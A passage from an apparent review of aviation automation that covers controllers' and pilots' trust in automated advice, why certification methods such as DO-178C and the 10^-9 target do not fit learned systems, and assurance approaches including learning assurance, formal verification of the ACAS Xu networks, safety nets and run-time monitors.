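Rare errors are harder to learn about. Suppose a controller sees 10,000 pieces of advice a year from a tool that makes a dangerous error once in 100,000. The controller would see one such error every ten years on average, and could easily come to believe that the tool never makes them. A hundred such controllers would see about ten a year between them, so a system for reporting and sharing errors could do more to calibrate trust than any one person's experience. An update to a learned system could also change where its weak spots are, and controllers would have to learn them again.

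### Test pilots with a hand near the switch

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tracked trust from minute to minute in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*. Ribbit, a Canadian company, had fitted a two-seat aircraft with a system that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself. A test pilot could sit on board or supervise from the ground. Two pilots and three engineers later watched recordings from about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023 and rated how much they had trusted the system on a scale from 0 to 1.

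They also rated how much trust they had needed at each moment. In this model, a person takes over when the trust required is higher than the trust they have:

- *Taxiing.* The pilots saw little risk and needed little trust. They sometimes took over anyway, because the system drove more gently than they liked and they became impatient.
- *Take-off.* The trust required rose with speed. The pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disconnected the system, and a sudden dip of the nose caused distrust even when it was safe.
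- *Cruise.* The system always held its course more precisely than the test pilot and gave a smoother ride, so trust slowly grew.
- *Landing.* The trust required was highest, because landing is difficult and leaves little room for error.

Trust followed performance well during cruise, but not in one kind of test, which measured how the aircraft responded to being rocked back and forth at increasing speed. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the computer was, although they knew the computer had finer control.

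Wang and colleagues attribute this to the feeling of control and the stress of the motion. The pilots may also have had a good reason, because a pilot who is flying can stop the movement at once, while one who is watching has to notice a problem and take over first. That can leave less time to correct a mistake, even when the system is more precise than the pilot.

The evidence has other weaknesses. It comes from five people, and five of the seven researchers worked for Ribbit. The participants also rated their past trust partly by what they saw themselves do in the recordings, such as switching the system off. The researchers then used those ratings to explain the same behaviour, so the argument is partly circular.

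### Do controllers prefer advice that copies them?

A system could learn how a controller usually resolves conflicts and suggest similar solutions. In MUFASA, an earlier European project, researchers tested this idea with 16 controllers by presenting their own past solutions to them as a computer's advice. The controllers accepted these solutions more often than others and responded to them faster, but still rejected them 25% of the time.

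In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to find out why controllers sometimes reject advice that matches their own earlier solutions. One possible reason was a dislike of advice from machines. Controllers rated a human source more favourably in questionnaires, but only five took part in that experiment, and some of the data for one of them was lost. Another possible reason was that controllers change their minds. Ten of the 14 solved the same conflict consistently all four times, while the other four varied. A controller may therefore reject an earlier solution because there are several good ones.

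#### The MAHALO experiment

The MAHALO project went further by using machine learning to produce the advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested the system with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32 in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn for one aircraft in each conflict.

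The researchers varied whose preferences the advice matched:

- *Personal* advice resembled the controller's own solutions.
- *Group* advice resembled those of the controllers as a group.
- *Optimised* advice ignored their preferences and aimed to keep the aircraft apart with as little extra flying as possible.

They also varied the explanation. Controllers saw the proposed heading alone, with a diagram showing which headings were safe, or with the diagram and a written reason. Each controller went through all nine combinations twice.

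How readily controllers accepted the advice and how much they agreed with it depended on how closely it matched their preferences. The distance left between aircraft mattered most for optimised advice, and controllers who normally left a similar distance were more positive about that advice. Explanations had no overall effect, but their effect varied with whose preferences the advice matched.

The study didn't have enough data to train a reliable model for each controller, so the researchers based the personal advice on patterns in each controller's solutions. Controllers in Italy could change advice but had no button to reject it, so their acceptance doesn't mean quite the same as that of the Swedish controllers.

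#### Accepting more advice without being safer

Westin and colleagues did not set out to test whether controllers could recognise unsafe advice. In the 2015 study, they told controllers that every proposal would resolve the conflict. Neither experiment can therefore show whether controllers' trust depended on how reliable the advice was.

Some of the controllers' preferences may still have been about safety. A controller who wants aircraft farther apart than the optimised advice puts them may be allowing for wind or a pilot's slow response. NATS instructors expected the same caution when they marked down Hawk for failing to "ensure" separation. A developer who treats such a preference as a habit to overcome could make the system less safe.

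An aid that copies a controller would also copy the controller's mistakes. Suppose a controller chooses a poor solution in one conflict out of 100. A perfect copy would recommend the same solution and seem to confirm it. If the aid instead made mistakes just as often but independently, both would be wrong together only about once in 10,000 conflicts. The controller would find the independent aid more annoying because it would disagree more often, but only that aid could alert the controller to a poor choice.

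Westin and colleagues warn that a well-designed explanation can increase trust while hiding the automation's errors. A written explanation helps if the controller can check it against the radar, but one that only sounds convincing makes a wrong answer easier to accept.

Researchers could test any of these features by including unsafe advice in the experiment. Suppose a new explanation raises the share of good advice that controllers accept from 70% to 90%, but also raises the share of bad advice they accept from 10% to 40%. The developer could truthfully report that acceptance had risen, even though controllers would be accepting four times as much bad advice and the gap between the two acceptance rates would have shrunk from 60 points to 50.

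### Passengers and the public

Passengers have much less evidence than crews, because they can't watch a system work over many flights and few of them know which systems are on board. They mostly have to trust the airline and the regulator. Wang and colleagues note that official approval helps build public confidence, and that the 737 MAX crashes damaged confidence in the organisations involved as well as in the technology. After an accident, the public can therefore lose trust even in systems that were not involved. People can also keep trusting a faulty system because the fault has not yet caused an accident.

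EASA asked 4,000 people in six European cities about urban air mobility, which includes air taxis and delivery drones. More than four-fifths had a "positive initial attitude", according to AIN's *EASA Surveys Europeans To Assess Public Acceptance of Urban Air Mobility* (2021). This attitude to a new industry doesn't show whether people would board an aircraft without a pilot. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people to choose between, for example, the same journey with two pilots, one pilot or none, at different prices. Even then, people might choose differently at an airport.

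EASA plans to ask the public about AI directly. EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, its summary of the professionals' survey, says that a second survey will follow. Money.ro, a Romanian business news site, reports that EASA planned it for 2026, with five scenarios:

- drones that land themselves safely
- AI that manages air traffic before flights take off
- AI that predicts when aircraft parts will fail
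- airliners that taxi by themselves
- AI that plans airport operations, including gates and delays

EASA wants to know whether people would let AI make decisions or only recommendations, and whether they think a person must always be able to intervene. It also plans to compare the public's answers with those of professionals. But none of the five scenarios involves AI choosing where an airliner diverts or keeping aircraft apart in flight, so the survey will provide little evidence of how passengers feel about either.

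According to Money.ro, the results will not determine whether EASA approves a system. Even a system that the public accepts will have to pass every technical test and the full certification process.

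## Why do present certification methods not fit learned systems?

Before an airline can carry passengers with a new system on board, the maker must convince a regulator that the system is safe. Engineers developed the methods for showing this for parts that wear out and programs that people write line by line. The methods work well for both, but a learned system gets its behaviour from training.

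### Severity classes and the 10⁻⁹ target

Safety engineers start by listing what could go wrong and how bad each result would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts these failure conditions into classes and gives a highest acceptable probability for each:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual development level |
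|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

A catastrophic failure condition has to be "extremely improbable", which means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time.

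A single failure, however unlikely, also must not cause a catastrophic failure condition. The European rule, CS 25.1309, sets the same two requirements, according to the training firm Sassofia (2024). Designers often meet both by duplicating equipment. If each of two independent computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

### Why software has no failure rate

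Running the same program on two computers gives no protection against a mistake in that program. A program doesn't wear out, so any mistake in it is there from the first day, and the program goes wrong whenever conditions trigger the mistake.

For this reason DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, does not assign software a failure probability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard's warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The calculation behind the 10⁻⁹ figure normally covers only hardware.

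Software gets a development level instead, which determines how thoroughly the developers must check their work. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes the standard as a set of objectives, activities that meet them, and evidence that the developers have met them. Much of the evidence consists of links between documents. For example:

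1. A system requirement says that a warning must sound if the aircraft is below 800 feet with its wheels up.
2. A more detailed requirement says how often the program reads the height, and what it does if two height sensors disagree.
3. A programmer writes code for that requirement and for nothing else.
4. A tester checks the warning at 799, 800 and 801 feet.

A reviewer can trace any line of code back to the reason for it. If there is no reason, someone has to remove the line or explain it.

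Developers rely on this process because they can't test every combination of inputs. A program that takes four readings, each with 1,000 possible values, has a trillion possible combinations. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems and lets developers use development assurance instead. So confidence in a level A program comes from how people built and checked it, rather than from measurements showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

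### Where a learned system breaks the chain

The system requirement for a neural network that recognises runways in camera images is easy to write, but the detailed requirement is not. For example, "a long paved strip with a white number at each end" leaves out grass runways and runways under snow, and sets no limit on how much of the strip may be in fog. Developers train the network on labelled pictures because they can't write the full description.

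The FAA's AI roadmap says that this breaks the links between requirements. The designer can't derive detailed requirements for the network from the ones above them, or show that together they cover what the system has to do. The trained network itself takes the place of the detailed requirements. Several ordinary checks then lose their value:

- *Reviewing the code.* A network may contain thousands of adjustable numbers. A reviewer can read every one of them without learning what the network does in fog.
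- *Measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised.* DO-178C requires this for the more critical levels. In a typical network, a single picture runs through nearly all the code, so one test could earn almost full marks.
- *Listing how each part can fail.* Engineers normally go through a design part by part and work out the effect of each failure. The FAA notes that they may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

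Faults can also come from the training data, even when the code has no errors. If nearly all the training pictures show dry runways, the network may do badly on wet ones, and checking the code will not reveal the problem.

Conditions can change after approval too. An airport may install brighter lights or repaint its markings in a way that no training picture showed. This changes the network's error rate even though the network itself is the same. Under the FAA's roadmap, the developer has to consider the conditions the system will meet over its whole life, and each retrained version needs its own safety assurance.

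The ordinary certification process still works for the computer that runs the network and for the code that does the arithmetic. The FAA also expects its existing regulations to be adequate for systems that don't change in service, because the regulations require only that equipment performs its intended function and that its failures are acceptable. But it considers the guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate. That guidance isn't compulsory, because the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls DO-178 an acceptable means of compliance "but not the only means". A developer may propose another method but has to persuade the regulator that it works.

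Some developers have also made the conventional process work at lower assurance levels. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite demonstrations up to level C, including one of a network that classifies runway signs, but they consider standard methods insufficient above that level.

### Three billion hours without a failure

If nobody can trace a network's behaviour to requirements, an obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count its failures. For a failure rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is

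P(no failure) = e^(−rT)

To have 95% confidence that the rate is below r, testers need this chance to be at most 5%. That gives T = ln(20) / r, or about 3 / r. For r = 10⁻⁹, they need 3 billion hours without a failure. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the time needed is:

| Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours | With 10 test aircraft | With 10,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 5 weeks | Under an hour |
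| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 years | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,000 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100,000 years | 100 years |

Testing alone can thus provide enough evidence for minor failure conditions, and perhaps for major ones with a large fleet or a good simulator, but not for catastrophic ones before the system enters service. Daniels and Tudor point out that developers also have to restart their count of test hours if they change the software. A company that retrains its network every month would therefore never accumulate many hours.

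The argument is much older than modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (NASA, 1993), Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. They calculated that 10,000 copies of a system that just met this target, running continuously, would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

They also examined a possible shortcut, in which developers fix each fault they find and use the trend to predict how reliable the program will become. For one program in an earlier experiment, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

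Daniels and Tudor go further and doubt that such calculations suit software at all. The formula assumes that the chance of failure stays the same every hour. Their counterexample is a program whose only fault is that it mishandles 29 February. If someone had started it on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020. Butler and Finelli defend the statistics, arguing that a program's inputs arrive unpredictably even though the program itself doesn't change. On either view, testing alone can't establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

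### Can designers avoid so much testing?

*Credit for architecture* is one answer. A designer can install several programs written by separate teams and let them vote. If the programs fail independently, the arithmetic for the two computers also applies to them, and testers only have to prove that each program fails at most once in 100,000 hours.

Butler and Finelli object that nobody can prove the programs fail independently. If the programs failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Daniels and Tudor report a later analysis of the same data in which voting among three versions reduced failures by a factor of five to nine. If failures had been independent, the factor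 would have been several hundred. Using different programs therefore helps, but much less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Two networks trained on the same pictures could easily share a weakness too.

Even for conventional software, regulators disagree about whether careful development is enough protection against a shared error that disables all the flight controls. According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA would not accept it as the only protection. As of 2022, EASA was still trying to settle the difference with the FAA.

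*Prior evidence* can also reduce the testing. Suppose reviews have made engineers 99% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and that if it has one, it fails once in a million hours. Three million hours without a failure would then lower the expected failure rate to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, with a thousandth of the testing in the table. But the engineers have to justify the 99%, which they might be able to do for a short program with a complete specification. A runway detector that misses 3% of its test pictures has faults, so they cannot use this argument for it unless the rest of the system makes those misses harmless.

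The FAA recommends starting with less critical uses, which avoid the problem. Its roadmap suggests functions whose failure would be minor, as well as small drones, for which level D may be enough even if a failure could mean losing control. But it is difficult to decide which failures are minor. An airport recommendation, for example, can look harmless because a pilot checks it. The FAA lets makers assume in a safety analysis that the crew will correct a failure if they will recognise it and have time to act, and it doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. However, no warning light comes on when a recommendation is bad, and Zhang's experiment showed how easily pilots accept bad recommendations. Makers who rely on the pilot should therefore have to test whether pilots notice them.

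### From a safety target to an error rate

For a minor failure condition, engineers can turn the safety target into a figure that they can check on the network itself. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, demonstrates this with a system that warns a crew who are about to taxi past a No Entry sign. A camera looks ahead, and a neural network searches each image for the sign. The calculation has four steps:

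1. Pilots look for the signs too, so a missing warning is minor. The limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, which breaks a failure down into its possible causes, gives missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Allowing for two signs on an average flight halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.
3. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
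4. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of failure is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. At p = 0.1 the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well within the limit. The limit itself corresponds to p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, so a network that misses one image in ten could be good enough. He also calculates that developers would need at least 26,393 independent samples to know the miss rate closely enough.

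The weak point is the assumption that errors in successive images occur independently. Successive images of a sign are nearly the same, and a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image. If glare hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next.

Suppose instead that, in the same example, glare makes the network miss 1 sign in 100 in all 12 images, and that the network misses 9.1% of the images of the other signs, independently of one another. The network still misses one image in ten on average, so it meets the requirement for single images. But the system now misses about 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

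The same formula would turn a target of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures into a miss rate of 2% per image, which many networks could probably achieve. Almost all of the apparent safety would come from the assumption of independence.

Pai knows that the assumption is false but uses it to set the requirements, and says that developers must check the finished system on realistic, connected sequences of images. By the rule of three used above, they would need about 15,000 encounters with signs and no missed sign to have 95% confidence in the limit. This would require a lot of taxiing, but it is possible. Pai also leaves out false alarms and other signs that the network could confuse with No Entry, and he accepts that this makes his present requirements too optimistic.

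### Is there a right answer to test against?

Pai counts a network's answer as correct if it matches the required one. For a road or taxiway sign, anyone can check the answer by looking at the picture. ACAS Xu has a table of advisories. Christensen and colleagues work with simplified versions of such tables, treating the table as the specification and comparing the network with it at every point. Once people have chosen the penalties used to compute the table, every entry has an answer.

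Only some parts of a diversion or priority decision are like this:

| Question | Can a tester mark the answer? |
|---|---|
| Is the runway long enough? | Yes, from the aircraft's performance data |
| Did the system avoid an airport that is worse than another in every respect? | Yes, whatever the weights |
| Is a better hospital worth 13 more minutes in the air? | Only after someone has set the weights |
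| Which of two aircraft in distress should land first if the expected deaths are equal? | No, because there is no agreed standard |

Butler and Finelli found that statistical testing could work only for slow systems that can run through tests quickly. They added that testers must also find out whether each answer is right. A diversion aid can be run through tests quickly, because it makes few decisions and a simulator can produce thousands of cases an hour, but judging its answers takes much longer. To show that an aid picks a bad airport less than once in 100,000 diversions, testers need 300,000 cases without a bad choice. If an expert takes ten minutes to judge each case, the judging takes 50,000 hours, or about 30 years for one person.

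The experts would also disagree. In Zhang's medical scenario, nearly half the pilots said they would normally have preferred a different airport from the one they chose. Testers could treat the majority's choice as correct, but then they would be measuring how conventional the system's choices are. An error rate of one in 100,000 has no clear meaning if good pilots disagree in one case out of three.

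Current methods also have no way to check the ethical choices built into a system's requirements. The FAA defines a failure as an event after which a part no longer functions as intended. If an aircraft glides to a crowded beach because its approved weights favour the beach, and people there die, nothing has failed in this sense, because the software has met its requirements. Development assurance includes checking that the requirements are complete and correct, but it offers no test for whether a bystander's life should count 1 or 1.5 times as much as a passenger's. The FAA's AI roadmap excludes the ethical use of AI except where it affects safety, such as when a health monitor works less well for some pilots.

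Judging whether a system's weights are sensible is also a problem for hand-written software. Garmin's test pilots had to make that judgment for Autoland, and no standard gave them the answer, but they could at least discuss a weight that someone had written down. A network trained on thousands of past diversions would also weigh hospital care against flying time, but the balance would depend on what the crews in those diversions happened to do. A regulator would have to infer that balance from the network's choices before deciding whether to approve it.

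## Which methods could show that a learned system is safe enough?

A learned system breaks the links between requirements and code, and no single method replaces them. Developers can partly replace them by controlling how people build the system, proving facts about the finished network, surrounding it with simpler equipment, or watching it work before anyone relies on it. Most of these methods require someone who can say what a correct answer is.

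### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Developers who can't trace a network's behaviour to written requirements can still control and record each step that produced it, an approach called learning assurance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA's process for learned systems has two Vs, forming a W. Steps 1 to 3 below make up the first V and produce a trained model. Steps 4 and 5 make up the second and put the model on the aircraft's computer.

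1. State what the system is for and the conditions in which it must work.
2. Collect data that cover those conditions, and check their quality.
3. Train the model and test whether it meets its requirements.
4. Write a complete description of the trained model, without details that matter only for training.
5. Build the model on the aircraft's hardware and check that it still behaves as it did after training.

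#### Stating the operating conditions

The conditions in step 1 are the operational design domain. The simplest way to define it is to list ranges, such as visibility above 1 kilometre and crosswind below 30 knots. Suppose the training flights include low visibility in calm air and strong crosswinds on clear days, but never both together. The list would still allow a landing in low visibility and a strong crosswind, a combination nobody has tested.

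Experts usually write the domain by hand, and such combinations are easy to miss. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recordings instead. Their method gives a new situation x a score αᵢ between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each recorded situation i, then combines the scores:

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

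If x scores 0.5 for one recording, 0.4 for another and 0 for the rest, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The situation is inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold. Developers set the threshold using recordings they have kept back, based on the share of normal situations they will accept excluding by mistake. They can also supply examples known to lie outside the domain. The method then shrinks the regions around nearby recordings until all of those examples score low.

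The result doesn't depend on the order of the data, and under stated assumptions the volume of the derived domain provably converges as data accumulate. A monitor could use this domain to warn a crew that the system has left it. However, a high score shows only that conditions resemble the recordings, and the network may still give wrong answers in those conditions.

#### Keeping the trained model's behaviour

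Engineers train networks on powerful computers and then move them to smaller ones, which may round numbers differently. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, show how much difference is acceptable. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a runway and must be within 10 metres in every test case. If the trained model is always within 8 metres, the version on the aircraft may differ from it by at most 2:

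error on the aircraft ≤ error after training + difference between the versions

The engineers therefore only have to show that the two versions stay within the 2 metres, instead of repeating every test of the trained model.

Valot and colleagues, of Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, describe four levels of detail for specifying the model. The least detailed gives only the mathematics. The next adds the number format, because a signed 8-bit integer overflows above 127. The third also fixes the order of the calculations, since adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the sum. The most detailed also fixes which part of the chip does each operation, so that the two versions agree to the last bit.

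Small differences matter most when a network picks between options with nearly equal scores, as the ACAS Xu networks often do.

The software that translates a network for the aircraft's chip can also hide changes to it. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) replaced a common translation program because its many transformations were hard to trace. Their program saves each step's result for a reviewer to inspect. So far they have used it to run a small image-recognition network on simulators.

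Learning assurance gives good evidence that a team chose its data sensibly and did not degrade the model when installing it on the aircraft, but it can't show that the model is right for inputs nobody tested. According to Valot and colleagues, EASA's guidance and the industry's draft standard, ED-324, covered only minor and major failure conditions in 2025. A system whose errors could destroy an aircraft needs stronger assurance.

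### Formal verification of the ACAS Xu networks

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a region, whereas a test checks only one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to the 45 neural networks that could replace the large table in ACAS Xu.

Each network has 300 neurons. A neuron is off and outputs zero if its input is negative. Otherwise, it is on and outputs its input unchanged. If engineers knew which neurons were on, the network would reduce to linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try.

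Reluplex, the researchers' program, avoids most of this work:

1. Engineers write down a property, and the program searches for an input that violates it.
2. It looks for values that satisfy the linear equations, and lets some neurons break the on-off rule for the moment.
3. It repairs those neurons one at a time.
4. If a neuron needs repairing five times, the program splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
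5. Meanwhile it narrows the range of each neuron's input. A neuron whose input can only be negative is always off and needs no split.

If every case ends in a contradiction, the program has proved that no input violates the property. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. The table shows some of the results, with the total computing time for all the networks in each row:

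| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved | 11 hours |
| "Strong right" if an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| No strong turn if the aircraft are far apart vertically | 1 | No answer before the time limit | – |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if the aircraft are far apart vertically | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
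| "Clear of conflict" never scores worst if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 | 23 hours |

The violation after "weak left" was a real fault, since the network disagreed with the table it was meant to copy. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 violations in the last row, however, reflect the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the property was stricter than it needed to be.

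#### Solvers in 2026

Programs that verify neural networks now compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds. The same problems originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

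The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. But the properties checked for image networks are much weaker. Typically, the property is that the answer stays the same if the pixels of one picture change slightly. One network classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, but a solver could prove for only 66% of the pictures that the correct answer would stay the same if each pixel's brightness changed by less than 1%. A proof of this kind for a runway detector would not cover the larger changes that snow on the runway makes to the picture.

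Solvers can be wrong too. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported results from the program that came fourth, and one from the winner. *Reluplex* used rounded arithmetic, which kept it fast but meant Katz and colleagues couldn't fully guarantee its answers. A regulator would therefore need evidence about the solver as well as the network. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require solvers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

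#### What a proof leaves out

Even a perfect proof about a network has gaps:

- *The sensors.* If an aircraft is 2 miles ahead and the sensors put it at 6, the network may give the right advisory for 6 miles. The proof still holds, and the aircraft may still collide.
- *The specification.* Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, distinguishes a sound check against a written property from evidence that the property captures what people need. The first does not supply the second. The proofs about Ethan's ethical ranking had the same limit.
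- *The result of following the advice.* A network can satisfy all ten properties and still issue a series of turns that ends in a collision. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to verify that obeying the networks keeps aircraft apart.

Engineers could write a rule that a diversion aid must never recommend a runway that is too short, and perhaps prove that the aid follows it, but they have no formula for recommending the airport a good captain would choose.

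### Safety nets

A safety net corrects a network's known errors. Christensen and colleagues built two of them for simplified, open-source models of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents:

1. They ran the network on every point in the original table.
2. Wherever the network disagreed with the table, they stored that point and the table's advisory in a smaller table.
3. In operation, the system looks in the smaller table first. If the point isn't there, it uses the network's answer.

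The method replaces every answer that is known to be wrong, rather than limiting what the network can output. A poor network is therefore as safe as a good one but needs a larger table of corrections. The networks matched the original table at 99.65% of points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents, which left roughly 7,500 corrections to store for turns and 810,000 for climbs and descents. With these corrections, the combined system agrees with the original table at every point.

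The guarantee covers only those points, and in flight the system rounds the real situation to the nearest one. The table for turns has 41 bearings covering 360 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can change another aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which moves its represented position about 0.4 nautical miles sideways when it is 5 nautical miles away. An earlier study proved agreement over whole regions between the points, but only for cases where both aircraft flew at fixed speeds and already lacked vertical separation.

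The models are also much simpler than the real system. The turn model fixes the speed of both aircraft at about 120 knots, while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. A realistic grid for ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, compared with 54,000 in the simplified model.

The results from Christensen and colleagues don't show that safety nets save memory. Their two safety nets take up about 5 and 223 megabytes, which they compare with at least 4 gigabytes for a full ACAS X table. But a list of the best advisory at each point of the simplified models, at one byte a point, would need only about 2 and 36 megabytes and give the same answers without any network. Safety nets might still save memory on the full tables.

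A safety net also requires that the right answer for every input be known before it is built. Collision avoidance meets this requirement because people have already computed the table, though the safety net will repeat any mistakes in it. Camera systems and diversion aids have no such table. For a diversion aid, ten factors with ten possible values each would make 10 billion cases, and someone would have to decide the best airport in every one.

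### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, also called the Simplex architecture, a simpler, verified monitor checks a complex function and switches to a safe fallback when the function reaches set limits. *GURU* (2026) notes its use in flight control and spacecraft. Auto GCAS works on the same principle, but it monitors a pilot instead of a complex function.

The fallback only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so it doesn't have to do the same job as the AI. In a drone that follows ASTM F3269, an industry standard for this design, the fallback might make the drone circle or end its flight, according to *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026).

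#### An AI that proposes separation instructions

Suppose two airliners are flying towards each other at the same height and closing at 16 nautical miles a minute. An AI system may propose any instruction, but the fallback is always for one aircraft to descend 1,000 feet to a level that the monitor has checked is free.

The monitor has to switch while the fallback still works. The crew may take 30 seconds to receive the instruction and respond, and the descent takes another 60 seconds. In those 90 seconds the aircraft close by 24 miles, and they must still be 5 miles apart at the end. If the monitor checks every 15 seconds, it needs another 4 miles in hand. The latest safe moment to switch is therefore

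24 + 5 + 4 = 33 nautical miles

The system then works as follows:

1. The AI proposes an instruction, such as a turn of 10 degrees to the left.
2. The monitor projects the paths of all nearby aircraft, with an allowance for wind and slow responses.
3. If every pair stays separated and the fallback remains available, the system sends the instruction.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the instruction and the AI can try again.
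5. If no accepted instruction has resolved the conflict by 33 miles, the system sends the fallback.

Even if half of the AI's proposals were nonsense, the aircraft would still stay apart as long as the monitor, the switch and the fallback all worked. Developers can therefore concentrate their strongest evidence on these smaller parts. Frequent use of the fallback would waste fuel and add to controllers' work, but that is much less serious than a loss of separation.

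The monitor can also apply rules that the AI has not learned. NATS instructors failed Hawk on safety partly because it didn't "ensure" separation. A monitor could reject any clearance that would become dangerous if the radio failed, even when the predicted paths look safe.

Run-time assurance can't make up for bad information that the AI and the monitor share. If both use a radar feed with the wrong height, the monitor could approve a dangerous instruction. Keeping aircraft safe in a crowded sector is an even harder problem. A computer can easily check all 190 pairs among twenty aircraft for conflicts, but the level below an aircraft may be occupied, and moving one aircraft may create a conflict with a third. The monitor would have to make sure that every aircraft always has an escape route, which may make it too complex to verify.

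#### A diversion may have no safe default

A monitor for diversions can enforce hard limits by rejecting an airport that is closed, is out of range or has too short a runway. This would have caught the mistake of the lone pilot who chose Lisbon without noticing that the airport was closed. But once the monitor has rejected a choice, it needs a safe alternative.

Circling works for a drone, but it leaves a crewed aircraft with fewer airports within reach. Suppose an aircraft has fuel for 50 minutes, not counting its reserve, and airports are 20, 35 and 45 minutes away. After circling for 10 minutes, it can no longer reach the furthest one. After 20 minutes, it can reach only the nearest. With a fire on board or no engine power, the crew can't safely wait at all.

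"Fly to the nearest usable airport" is a better default, and it is probably right for a fire. But if a passenger has a heart attack, the nearest airport may not be near a suitable hospital. When Hamburg closed in Zhang's experiment, the obvious alternative was filling up with other traffic. The rule is simple enough to prove that a system follows it, but the proof would not show that following it is safe in a given emergency.

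A capable crew on board can serve as the fallback if they notice the system's bad advice. Without such a crew, the system could fall back on a hand-written ranking like the one in Garmin's Autoland. That ranking suits the emergency Garmin designed it for, but it doesn't justify removing healthy pilots from an airliner.

### Simulation, shadow operation and staged release

#### Simulation

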